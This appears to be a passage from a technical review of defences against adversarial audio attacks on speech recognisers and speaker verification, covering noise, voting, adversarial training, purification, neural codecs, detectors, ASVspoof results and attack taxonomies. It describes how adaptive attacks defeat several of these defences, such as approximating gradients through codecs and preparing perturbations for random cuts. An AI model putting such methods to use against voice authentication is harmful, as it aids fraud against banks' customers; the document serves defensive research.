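A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know about the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows how it works and designs the attack to defeat it. Abdullah and colleagues, like Lan and colleagues, hold that a usable defence must at least work against a non-adaptive attacker. Lan and colleagues review seven papers on speaker recognition defences, only two of which tested more than this minimum.

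Adding random noise to recordings can be a much weaker defence when the attacker accounts for the noise. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked a verification model whose equal error rate was 1.25% on ordinary speech. A white-box attack raised the rate to 69.35%. When they added white noise, about 12 dB weaker than the speech, to every recording before verification, the error rate under attack fell to 3.80%. It rose to 41.60% when the attacker could compute gradients through the noise and the model together.

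The last figure may be too pessimistic. A perturbation that works under random noise in general should usually work without noise too, but the recordings made to work despite the noise had almost no effect on the model without it (2.40%). Perhaps the search fitted the perturbation to one sample of noise, which the test then reused. A real attacker couldn't predict that sample.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Voting for the right answer*, found a much smaller effect with a related defence. Their system makes K noisy copies of a recording and averages the copies' scores with that of the original:

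s_vote = (s₀ + s₁ + … + s_K) / (K + 1)

The perturbation works only in a small region around the original recording, so most of the noisy copies should fall outside it. Without the defence, the attack raised the false acceptance rate from 2.24% to 71.83%. Using five noisy copies reduced this to 10.66% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 13.29% when the attacker did. The defence was less effective against concealment. Between 25% and 28% of altered recordings of the right speaker still failed to match, compared with 75% without the defence.

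Voting also increases the computation required of both the attacker and the defender. With 50 copies, each step of an adaptive attack takes about 51 times as much computation, and the defender has to run the model 51 times for every caller. Wu and colleagues found that about ten copies were enough against an attacker who didn't know about the defence.

The method is hard to classify. Lan and colleagues list it under detection, although it never labels a recording as an attack. Bai and colleagues class adding noise as purification, a category that fits voting better.

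### Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training makes attacks part of the training process. For each batch of recordings, the developer does the following:

1. Hold the model fixed and search for a perturbation that increases its error, within a limit on size.
2. Pair the altered recording with the correct transcript or speaker of the original.
3. Hold the altered recording fixed and adjust the model to reduce its error, usually on the unaltered recording as well.
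4. Move to the next batch and search again, because the old perturbations may no longer fool the updated model.

In symbols, the developer solves

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Lan and colleagues add that someone must label every adversarial example by hand, but this seems mistaken, because the label of the original still applies.

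Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2020 that adversarial training makes a model less accurate on ordinary speech, which a company selling voice assistants would not accept. They also argued that it can't help against signal-processing attacks if altered and ordinary recordings have nearly the same features.

### Does it cost accuracy?

Later results support the first objection for clean speech, though the loss of accuracy is often modest. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares four versions of adversarial training on Whisper-small. All four raised the word error rate on ordinary English speech by about a fifth, from 4.75% to between 5.70% and 5.86%. They also cut the error rate under a standard gradient attack from 61% to between 8% and 10%. In the experiment by Nafez and colleagues, the usual form of adversarial training increased errors on clean speech by a similar proportion.

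Training on adversarial examples can make a speech recogniser more accurate on noisy speech. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), this method reduced the average error rate over four test sets from 11.05% to 9.49%. The error rate rose slightly on clean speech, from 3.21% to 3.51%, but fell from 18.11% to 14.75% on recordings with both background noise and a different microphone channel.

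For speaker recognition, Kamel and colleagues describe a study in which adversarial training was the most effective defence against white-box attacks on files, though it again reduced performance somewhat on ordinary speech. But in an earlier experiment that Lan and colleagues review, a related method reduced the equal error rate under attack only from 11.89% to 8.31%, compared with 4.87% without an attack.

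Many of these gains assume a non-adaptive attacker. The recordings in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* came from a search on the original Whisper-small, so they show how well attacks transfer to the retrained models. An attacker with a copy of a retrained model could run the search directly on that model.

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) tested defences against adaptive attackers. It studied 22 input transformations and combined various ones with adversarial training. One new transformation, applied to the features, raised accuracy by 13.62% over adversarial training alone against an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. It also made the attack take about a hundred times as much effort, a measurement missing for all five defences in the 2020 table. Adding other transformations did not necessarily help.

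### Does it fail when the features are the same?

The second objection is still largely untested. Lan and colleagues found that all the speaker recognition defences they reviewed had been tested only against optimization attacks. The objection holds in principle for hidden commands, but not for the Kenansville attack, which changes the features, so training on Kenansville recordings might help.

More broadly, adversarial training prepares a model only for the kinds of change it was trained on. The feature attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which generates new speech instead of adding a small perturbation, remained nearly as effective against the retrained versions of Whisper-small.

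### Filtering and compression

A defender who can't retrain the model can change the audio instead. *De-AntiFake* (2025) divides these purification methods into transformation (such as filtering, smoothing or compression) and reconstruction (in which a model generates a clean version of the recording). Both rely on speech withstanding the changes better than the perturbation does.

A median filter, for example, replaces each sample with the middle value of the sample and its neighbours. In the sequence 3, 4, 90, 5, 4, a filter three samples wide replaces 90 with 5. This removes isolated spikes, but it can also remove abrupt changes that are part of the speech. In the voting experiment, a median filter raised the false rejection rate for ordinary recordings from 2.56% to 19.55%.

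On Whisper-small, a low-pass filter reduced the error rate under the standard gradient attack from 61% to 16%, but raised the error rate on ordinary speech from 4.75% to 6.45%. Against a stronger version of the attack that uses momentum, the filter only reduced the error rate from 78% to 39%.

CommanderSong and Devil's Whisper suggest downsampling, which stores fewer samples per second and so discards detail that the attacks they describe need. Chen and colleagues note that downsampling might itself be open to attack. In image recognition, attackers have made pictures that show something different after the system shrinks them, and the apparent content of a recording might similarly change when it is downsampled.

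### Reconstructing the speech

Reconstruction uses a model that has learned what speech normally looks like. Wu and colleagues trained networks to repair damaged recordings, then placed them in front of a speaker verification model to clean its input. To create the damage, they blanked out short stretches of time and bands of frequencies and changed some of the values. The networks learned to restore the original without seeing any attack examples. The hope is that they will also repair the perturbations an attack adds.

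The ten networks that cut the equal error rate to 22.94% against an attacker unaware of the defence also raised it from 8.87% to 17.32% on ordinary speech. Simple filters had higher error rates than the networks on both attacked and ordinary speech. With a Gaussian filter, the rates were 31.60% and 30.30% respectively.

Diffusion models repair noise instead. Purification with such a model first mixes random noise into the recording:

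x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

Here x is the recording, n is random noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that shrinks with each step t, so later steps contain less speech and more noise. The model then removes the noise step by step. The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and because the model was trained on ordinary speech, it should not restore the perturbation as it removes the noise.

AudioPure, the first well-known purifier of this kind for audio, reduced Whisper-small's error rate from 61% to 8% under the standard gradient attack. With AudioPure, the error rate was still 42% under a stronger waveform attack and 71% under the feature attack. The feature attack produces clean-sounding speech, with no layer of noise for the purifier to remove. So a defence that needs no attack examples can't necessarily resist every attack, although Lan and colleagues reason that it could in theory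 and would rate AudioPure as highly general because it needs none.

Purification can also interfere with other defences. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that a spoofing detector looks for subtle traces of speech synthesis, which a purifier may erase along with the perturbation. A bank that uses both should probably give the detector the original recording, but then the purifier doesn't protect the detector.

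### Neural codecs and the choice of attack

A neural codec compresses speech with trained networks. An encoder turns the audio into lists of numbers, and the codec replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each later codebook approximates the error left by the previous ones.

Suppose the codebooks contain single numbers, with 0, 5 and 10 in the first and −2, 0 and 2 in the second. The value 7.3 becomes 5 + 2 = 7. If a perturbation shifts it to 7.4, the result is still 7, so the perturbation disappears. But a shift to 7.6 makes 10 the nearest entry in the first codebook, and the result jumps to 10 − 2 = 8. Using more codebooks preserves more of both the speech and the perturbation.

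Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three such codecs in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. All their attacks were untargeted. The table gives word error rates, with the largest change to any sample as a percentage of the recording's peak:

| Defence | Whisper, unaware attacker, 0.1% | wav2vec 2.0, unaware attacker, 0.1% | Whisper, first adaptive attack, 0.5% |
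|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% | 7.0% |

Without an attack or a codec, the rates were 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0. At these very low bitrates, the neural codecs clearly outperformed the older MP3 and Opus, which harmed wav2vec 2.0 more than the attack did.

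The results in the last column suggest a weak attack rather than a strong defence. The adaptive attacker knew about the codec and could make changes five times as large, yet caused fewer errors through the neural codecs than the unaware attacker did. The adaptive attacker had computed the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged, much as Carlini and Wagner had done for MP3. This is a poor approximation for a codebook. In the example above, it would have the output move by 0.1 when the input moves from 7.3 to 7.4, but the output doesn't move at all.

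Prescott and colleagues therefore built a second adaptive attack. While searching, the attacker replaces the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all the entries:

w_j = exp(−d_j² / τ) / Σ_k exp(−d_k² / τ)

Here d_j is the distance to entry j. Raising the value from 7.3 to 7.4 gives slightly more weight to the entry 10, so the attacker can see which way the output is moving. Lowering τ during the search brings the average closer to the real codec's output, and the final test uses the real codec.

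This attack caused substantially more errors, especially with a small or moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had worked best against the unaware attacker, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation. That advantage largely disappeared against the new attack, so a codec tuned against the unaware attacker would have been little better than one with a different setting.

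The comparison with ordinary compression is also less certain than it appears in the table, because MP3 and Opus were not tested against an attack designed specifically for them. The second attack may not be the strongest possible against the neural codecs, since Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for τ throughout.

### Learning which noise to add

Bai and colleagues tested which part of diffusion purification makes it effective against attacks. With one step of AudioPure, the equal error rate under attack was 3.85%. When they kept the added noise but skipped the denoising, the error rate was 4.05%, and processing took about a tenth of the time. Without the noise, the error rate returned to 69.35%.

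This makes sense because one step barely changes the recording. With the schedule Bai and colleagues use for their own purifier, the first step multiplies the recording by 0.99995 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is practically the same as adding the plain noise in their earlier test.

Their purifier replaces part of the random noise with noise that a network chooses for each recording. They call it positive-incentive noise, meaning noise that makes a task easier. They train the network on pairs of ordinary and attacked recordings, keeping the verification model fixed, and minimise

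max(0, m − s(x, P(x))) + max(0, m − s(x, P(x + δ))) + γ · (energy of the noise)

P is the purifier and s is the similarity between two recordings' embeddings. With the margin m set to 0.9, training pushes both purified recordings towards a similarity of 0.9 with the original speech. The last term keeps the noise from becoming too strong.

The table gives equal error rates. The aware attacker knows the purifier's design and weights, and the times include verification on a powerful graphics card:

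| Defence | Ordinary speech | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker | Processing per second of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – | – |
| Plain noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% | 6 ms |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% | 50 ms |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% | 14 ms |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% | 14 ms |
| Learned noise, simply added | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% | 14 ms |

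Learned noise is no better than plain noise against an unaware attacker, but it causes fewer errors on ordinary speech. It is also more than three times as fast as AudioPure and about equally resistant to an aware attacker. Neural codecs took 17 or 18 milliseconds in the same test. The codec that did best on ordinary speech had an equal error rate of 1.70% on that speech and 18.85% against an unaware attacker.

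The gap between plain noise and AudioPure under the aware attack is surprising, because the two change the audio in almost the same way. The denoising step may provide some real protection, or it may only make the gradient harder for the attacker to follow. The gap is also consistent with the suspicion that the plain-noise test reused its noise. Bai and colleagues did not test AudioPure's noise without its denoising against an aware attacker, which would have helped explain the gap.

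The purifier also worked on three verification models not used to train it, with equal error rates between 0.70% and 2.90% under attack. But the adaptive test used only one attack, with 50 steps. On the unprotected model, going from 50 to 200 steps raised the equal error rate from 69% to 81%, so an attack with more steps might also do better against the purifier.

They also tested FakeBob, which estimates gradients from queries, and the two-step version of the defence cut FakeBob's success rate from 76.6% to 2.4%. They report adaptive tests only for white-box attacks, but a FakeBob attacker who queries the protected system adapts to the purifier without knowing it exists, because every score the system returns already includes the purifier's effect.

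### Should a strong defence avoid machine learning?

Abdullah and colleagues argue that a strong defence should not rely on machine learning, because an attacker can fool the added model too. By that standard, the cleaning networks, AudioPure, neural codecs and learned noise are weak, while filtering, MP3 compression and adding plain noise would pass.

The results don't support ranking defences this way. In the test by Bai and colleagues, the defences most and least resistant to an aware attacker, at 9.35% and 53.30%, were both learned purifiers, and plain noise was among the least resistant. MP3 contains no trained model, but the first adaptive attack in the codec study got through it easily. In the voting experiment, a Gaussian filter left false acceptances at 57% against an unaware attacker and 60% against an aware one. Attackers using hidden commands and ultrasound had already exploited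 fixed formulas and microphones without fooling any added model.

The argument is stronger for attacks on training. A median filter has no training data to poison, whereas the SyntheticPop attack corrupted a live-speech detector through its training data. A learned purifier also needs retesting whenever its developer retrains it. These are reasons to record whether a defence contains a trained model, but that doesn't show how strong the defence is. To judge its strength, a reader needs to know which adaptive attack the defence was tested against and whether that attack did more damage than one that ignored the defence.

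## Defences that detect an attack

A detector leaves the audio and the model as they are, and flags recordings that look suspicious. Some detectors look for a perturbation, some for sound from a loudspeaker and some for a synthetic voice. Each of these can occur without the others, and none of them proves that an attack is under way:

| Recording | Perturbation | Loudspeaker | Synthetic voice | Attack |
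|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered speech uploaded as a file | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A customer's real voice, recorded and replayed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A cloned voice fed directly into a phone call | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered speech played to a smart speaker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stranger using a plastic pipe to sound like a customer | No | No | No | Yes |
| A person who can't speak using a text-to-speech device | No | Yes | Yes | No |

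A bank that checks only for synthetic voices would miss replayed recordings and attackers who speak through a pipe to change their voice, and it might lock out customers who use a text-to-speech device to speak.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

A perturbation designed for a whole recording may stop working when the recording is cut short. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses this to detect attacks. Its detector transcribes the first half of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. One ordinary recording began "then good bye said the rats", and its first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps". After an attack had changed the full transcript to "hey google", the first half gave "he is".

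DeepSpeech, the model under attack, processes audio in both directions, so its output for the first half of a recording depends partly on the second half. A perturbation can exploit that dependence, but cutting the recording removes it.

Yang and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary recording, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.93 on one dataset and 0.94 on another.

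An attacker who knows where the detector cuts can search for a perturbation that works on both the part and the whole:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖² + c · [ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)_k, t_k)]

Here (x + δ)_k is the first part of the altered audio, and t_k is the matching part of the attacker's phrase t. When attacker and defender both used the first half, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on how the detector compared the transcripts. When the defender cut at two-thirds, the AUC was as high as 0.97. When the defender cut at a random point, it was as high as 0.89, or 0.83 if the attacker had prepared for three different cuts.

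*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack that fooled the detector every time with very little extra perturbation, although Yang and colleagues had concluded that random cuts make the detector robust. The attack prepared for many cuts at once, much as attackers prepare audio for many simulated rooms.

### Comparing several recognisers

An attack that fools one recogniser may fail on another. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) borrows a method from safety-critical software such as flight control. In that method, separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the versions are unlikely to share a mistake, and the system compares their results.

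One detector protects DeepSpeech 0.1.0 by sending the same audio to DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google's speech service and Amazon's. It converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so words that sound alike count as similar. It then scores how closely the DeepSpeech 0.1.0 transcript matches each of the others, and a small classifier uses the three scores to decide whether the audio is an attack. In one example, an attack altered a recording of "I wish you wouldn't" so that DeepSpeech 0.1.0 transcribed it as "a sight for sore eyes". DeepSpeech 0.1.1 returned "I wish you live", and the two commercial services returned the original words.

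The detector was 99.88% accurate on 2,400 ordinary and 2,400 altered recordings, with about one false alarm and five missed attacks. It was still 99.56% accurate with DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as the only comparison. Accuracy fell below 80% with Kaldi, which made more mistakes on ordinary speech.

These results depend on attacks not transferring between recognisers, and every altered recording in the test was made to fool DeepSpeech 0.1.0 alone. Zeng and colleagues expected transferable attacks to appear eventually, so they simulated them without making any audio. For example, to represent an attack that also fools Google's service, they took a high similarity score from an ordinary recording and used it as Google's score. A detector trained on simulated attacks that fooled all but one of the four recognisers was 97.2% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. But a detector trained on attacks that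 fool DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and Google caught only 16% of those that fool both versions of DeepSpeech and Amazon.

Some attacks now transfer between recognisers, especially well between self-supervised models. A defender should therefore probably combine different kinds of recogniser, such as Whisper and a self-supervised model.

Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that their detector will probably fail if the original words resemble the attacker's command. "Lock the front door" and "unlock the front door" sound similar, so the detector might treat the difference as an ordinary transcription error.

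### Comparing transcripts before and after a transformation

WaveGuard needs only one recogniser. It transcribes the audio, transforms it, transcribes it again, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by too many characters. One recording altered by an attack was transcribed as "hey google" before the transformation and as its original words, "this is no place for you", afterwards.

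Hussain and colleagues tested five transformations. Three are simple: rounding each sample to 6 bits, downsampling and filtering. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. One reduces the audio to 80 mel bands, discards the phase and estimates a new waveform. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), treats each sample as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

x(n) = Σ_k a_k · x(n − k) + e(n)

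The weights a_k describe the resonances of the vocal tract, and e(n) represents the sound from the vocal cords. The detector keeps 20 weights for each 25-millisecond window and replaces e(n) with random noise. This removes a perturbation unless it changes the resonances.

When attackers were unaware of the detector, all five transformations detected three targeted attacks with 95% to 100% accuracy and a universal perturbation with 83% to 92% accuracy. The universal perturbation was harder to detect because it only garbled the transcript instead of replacing it with a completely different phrase.

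Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it, searching for perturbations that produce the attacker's phrase both before and after the transformation. The loudness figures below use Carlini and Wagner's scale, on which a more negative value means a quieter perturbation. Without a detector, the attack needed only −45 dB. Half of the test recordings were altered, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing:

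| Transformation | Loudness of the perturbation | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −44 dB | 50% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | −37 dB | 50% |
| Downsampling | −33 dB | 50% |
| LPC | −29 dB | 86% |
| Mel bands | −29 dB | 95.5% |
| LPC | −17 dB | 50% |
| Mel bands | −15 dB | 50% |

The two methods that rebuild the speech were clearly harder to defeat. But the 95.5% figure is somewhat flattering, because only 34% of those altered recordings gave the attacker's exact phrase even before the transformation. Hussain and colleagues point out that people would clearly hear the perturbations that finally defeated these methods, although listeners might blame the loudspeaker, as many did with CommanderSong.

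With rounding, the AUC fell to 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The altered recordings had become more stable than ordinary speech. A defender could flag transcripts that change suspiciously little, but the attacker could then adapt to that too.

As with the neural codecs, a weak attack can make this defence look strong. Yang and colleagues needed a perturbation of about −9 dB to get past rounding to 8 bits, but Hussain and colleagues got past the coarser 6-bit rounding at −37 dB. Yang and colleagues built their perturbation from whole multiples of the rounding step, which forced every change to be large.

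Transcript comparison can also miss hidden and ultrasonic commands. When one of these attacks succeeds, the system transcribes the attacker's words correctly, so other recognisers may well produce the same transcript.

### Perturbations in speaker verification

In speaker verification, a detector can compare scores instead of transcripts. It measures how similar the recording is to the enrolled voice before and after cleaning it, for example by regenerating it with a vocoder, and treats a sharp change as a sign of an attack. Wang, Lei and colleagues point out that this assumes the attacker prepared the audio on the same model that the detector uses. If the attacker used a different model, the score may barely change.

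In September 2025 they published a dataset for testing such detectors, with about 630,000 attack recordings lasting 800 hours in total. They also presented a detector that learns only from genuine speech, in the hope that it will recognise attacks it has never seen. Its basic version describes each recording by a vector z and looks for a small sphere, with centre c and radius R, that contains most genuine speech:

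minimise R² + average of max(0, ‖z − c‖² − R²)

The detector flags any recording whose features fall outside the sphere. However, genuine speech varies a great deal. After training on audiobooks, the basic version wrongly flagged 8.0% of other audiobook recordings and 65.7% of YouTube clips. The full version uses separate spheres for features from different layers of the network, and trains on both kinds of speech so that their features become more alike. These changes reduced the rates to 2.6% for audiobooks and 19.9% for YouTube clips.

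The full version of the new detector had an equal error rate of 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for an older detector that compares scores. The older detector wrongly flagged slightly fewer YouTube clips (17.3%) but missed 30% of attacks, while the new one missed 11.2%. Wang, Lei and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the new detector.

It is also unclear whether the detector is responding partly to traces of playback. About 93% of the attack recordings in the dataset had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone, while the genuine speech came straight from existing collections. Testing the detector on genuine speech played through the same equipment would help to separate the effect of playback from that of the attack.

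### Loudspeakers and live speakers

Some detectors check directly for playback. Blue and colleagues detect the energy that loudspeakers produce at frequencies below the range of the human voice. Their method works from about 5 metres away. VoicePop detects the small pops that a person's breath makes when it hits the microphone. It works only within about 6 centimetres, so it suits a phone held close to the mouth but not a smart speaker across the room.

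Blue and colleagues detect the low-frequency sound that a loudspeaker adds, so an attack could get through if the microphone picks up little bass. VoicePop detects the speaker's breath, and a foam cover over the microphone could make it reject a genuine user. A command sent by laser involves neither a loudspeaker nor breath, so it should pass the low-frequency check but fail the breath check.

An uploaded file avoids both checks, and a traditional phone call removes the low-frequency cue along with everything else below about 300 Hz.

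### Synthetic voices

Spoofing countermeasures are detectors trained to distinguish genuine from synthetic speech. Since 2015, researchers have compared them in a series of public challenges called ASVspoof (ASV stands for automatic speaker verification). *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the fifth challenge, in which 53 teams took part. The speech recordings came from nearly 2,000 people using their own equipment, whereas earlier editions used about 100 people in studio conditions.

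The final test contained 16 attacks, none of which appeared in the training data. Some teams trained only on the data supplied, while others started from large pretrained speech models, which worked much better. After the challenge, the organisers tested four of the five best systems with pretrained models on older ASVspoof data and on clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet:

| Test data | Equal error rates of the four systems |
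|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone transmission | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians | 6.9–14.7% |

The ASVspoof 5 test already used unfamiliar generators, so these alone can't explain the higher error rates on the other data. The genuine speech and recording conditions had also changed, and Wang, Delgado and colleagues conclude that the detectors had overfitted to particular datasets.

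Newer speech generators aren't necessarily harder to detect. For teams that used only the supplied data, the hardest attack to detect came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech, and two of the easiest came from recent voice-cloning systems. For teams with pretrained models, MaryTTS was among the easiest.

Training on more datasets helped only a little. In a separate experiment, the best combination of training data gave an average equal error rate of 11% over 14 test sets, but the rates ranged from 1.6% to 25.9%.

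Seven of the 16 attacks were adversarial. Some used Malafide, a filter that helps synthetic speech pass a spoofing detector, and some used Malacopula, which targets speaker verification. Adding Malafide to one synthetic voice made it much harder to detect for teams that used only the supplied data. Malacopula had less effect on standalone detectors than on systems that also verified the speaker. Adversarial attacks were generally harder to detect than ordinary synthetic speech, though the difference was smaller with pretrained models.

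An earlier overview, also called *ASVspoof 5* (2024), reports that the attacks were tested on surrogate detectors. The results therefore measure how well attacks transfer to the teams' systems, not how well those systems resist adaptive attackers. An attacker with access to a particular detector could probably do better, and Kamel and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks can bypass existing countermeasures.

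Neural codecs leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those left by speech generators. One such codec, EnCodec, was the hardest form of compression for detectors in the challenge. It was also among the codecs that removed perturbations well when placed in front of Whisper. A bank that used it for that purpose could cause its spoofing detector to classify customers' genuine speech as synthetic. Wang, Delgado and colleagues think the definition of spoofed speech may have to change as more ordinary audio passes through neural networks.

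### When attacks are rare

Most of these tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a real service would receive. Suppose a bank receives one attack in every 10,000 calls, and its detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of genuine calls. In 10,000 calls, it would flag the one attack and about 100 genuine calls, so only about one in 101 flagged calls would be an attack. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

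At the same rate of attacks, the detector by Wang, Lei and colleagues would raise about 260 false alarms per attack if callers' speech resembled audiobooks, and nearly 2,000 if it resembled YouTube clips. The multiversion detector would raise only about four, but that estimate rests on a single false alarm in 2,400 recordings, and the true figure could plausibly be above 20. Hussain and colleagues report very high detection rates for two attacks with no false alarms, but they tested only 100 ordinary recordings. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of recordings would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100.

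Whether false alarms matter depends on what they cost. ASVspoof 5 ranks detectors by

cost = β · (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of spoofed speech accepted)

Wang, Delgado and colleagues call an accepted spoof a "false alarm", the opposite of what the term means in this report. The constant β combines the frequency of attacks with the cost of each kind of error. It is about 1.9 in the challenge, which would suit a service where 5% of calls are spoofed and accepting a spoof costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer.

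With β at 1.9, a detector that makes each kind of error 3.3% of the time has a cost of about 0.1, compared with 1 for accepting every call. If only one call in 10,000 is spoofed and the relative costs stay the same, β rises to about 1,000 and the detector's cost to about 33, so the bank would be better off without it. But if a successful fraud costs 10,000 times as much as rejecting a customer, β falls to about 1 and the detector is worthwhile. The bank could also respond to an alarm by asking a security question, which would greatly reduce the cost of each false alarm.

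A bank must also choose its threshold before it knows which calls are attacks. The challenge's main ranking instead uses whichever threshold works best on the test data. The top system with a pretrained model gave scores between 0 and 1, but the organisers' preset threshold was −log β, or about −0.64, so the system would have accepted every recording. Converting each score y to log(y / (1 − y)) largely solved the problem.

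Combining detectors involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a bank checks calls for perturbations, loudspeakers and synthetic voices. About one call in 10,000 is an attack, and each check independently flags 1% of genuine calls by mistake. If the bank stops a call after any one alarm, it will stop about 300 genuine calls per attack. If it requires two alarms, it will stop about three, but it will miss a replayed recording that triggers only the loudspeaker check.

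## Using a taxonomy to compare published work

A taxonomy helps compare attacks only if it records the conditions that affect their success. The three broadest schemes record different conditions, and five cases show how they differ. The cases are Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, the Kenansville attack, DolphinAttack's ultrasonic commands, the songs with hidden commands from Devil's Whisper, and a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to get past a bank's speaker verification.

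### Five cases under three schemes

| Case | Abdullah and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kamel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Direct optimization, targeted, clean, white-box, file | Acoustic model, targeted, white-box, digital | Adversarial, targeted, white-box, over-the-line |
| Kenansville | Signal processing, untargeted, clean, no-box, file or telephone | Pre-processing, untargeted, black-box, physical | Adversarial, untargeted, black-box, over-the-line |
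| DolphinAttack | Miscellaneous, targeted, inaudible, black-box, over-the-air | Sensor, targeted, black-box, physical | No clear class, targeted, black-box, over-the-air |
| Devil's Whisper | Direct optimization, targeted, clean, black-box, file or over-the-air | Acoustic model, targeted, black-box, physical | Adversarial, targeted, grey-box, both routes |
| Cloned voice | Not covered | Not covered | Deepfake, targeted, black-box, both routes |

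The first two columns follow the surveys' own tables. Kamel and colleagues leave out papers that are only about speech recognition, so most of the last column applies their definitions to attacks they don't cover.

The schemes assign the same goal to every attack but classify its route to the system differently. Abdullah and colleagues list Kenansville as an attack by file or telephone. Chen and colleagues use only two routes, digital and physical, and list Kenansville as physical, which they define as broadcasting a signal over the air. Kamel and colleagues group phone calls with uploaded files as over-the-line. Only the first scheme would let a reader look up attacks that work over a phone call.

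The schemes also classify attacker knowledge differently. Kamel and colleagues elsewhere call any attack without gradients black-box, but in their taxonomy an attack is black-box only if the attacker sees just an accept or reject decision, and grey-box if the attacker sees scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* lists Devil's Whisper as using confidence scores, which makes it grey-box by this rule and black-box by the other two.

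DolphinAttack fits none of Kamel and colleagues' four classes. They mention ultrasound under delivery and under "environmental manipulation", one of their types of attack audio, but their comparison table omits that dimension. If the ultrasound carried a cloned voice, the attack would presumably count as a deepfake. The table has no column for what people hear, so this silent attack would then have the same description as a cloned voice played aloud.

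The two versions of the Kenansville attack belong at different complexity levels. The simpler version discards half of the components of one phoneme without any search. This is a single transformation, so it belongs at level 1, below the range of 2 to 4 that the table gives for adversarial attacks. The other version uses the system's responses to up to 15 queries to adjust the amount discarded, so it belongs at level 4.

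Neither of the other two schemes includes the cloned voice. Chen and colleagues exclude speaker verification. Abdullah and colleagues include it but cover only attacks that exploit a specific part of the pipeline, so they exclude replay. A good clone probably doesn't exploit a specific part either, since the system correctly finds that the voice resembles the customer's.

### By module or by threat model

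Chen and colleagues argue that classifying attacks by module shows which parts of a system researchers have studied heavily and which need more attention. They criticise Abdullah and colleagues for organising the literature by threat model, which doesn't show this.

The paper's table of 46 works supports the argument. Of these, 24 mainly target the acoustic model, the network that turns features into sounds or characters. Another 11 target the sensor, 4 the transmission channel, 4 the language stages and only 3 pre-processing.

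The language stages best show what the threat-model scheme misses. Most attacks there exploit words that sound alike. For example, an attacker can publish an Alexa skill (a voice application from an outside developer) whose name sounds like a legitimate skill's, so a user who asks for the real one may get the impostor. Abdullah and colleagues set aside attacks based on homophones such as "flour" and "flower" because these exploit no specific part of the pipeline. But their pipeline ends with the transcript. Chen and colleagues' pipeline also includes the component that acts on the text, and these attacks clearly belong there.

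The counts are less reliable than they look, though, because many attacks involve several modules and Chen and colleagues assign each one to its "main target". For example, CommanderSong and the attacks by Yakura and Sakuma and by Szurley and Kolter all used gradients and prepared the audio for playback, but Chen and colleagues class Yakura and Sakuma's attack under the transmission channel and the other two under the acoustic model.

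A little-studied module isn't necessarily a neglected danger either. Chen and colleagues suspect that the language stages have attracted few attacks because most language components are not differentiable, so the usual gradient methods don't apply. The number of published attacks on a module may therefore partly reflect which tools researchers had. Attacks on newer systems such as Whisper are also harder to assign to a module, because these systems have no separate acoustic and language models.

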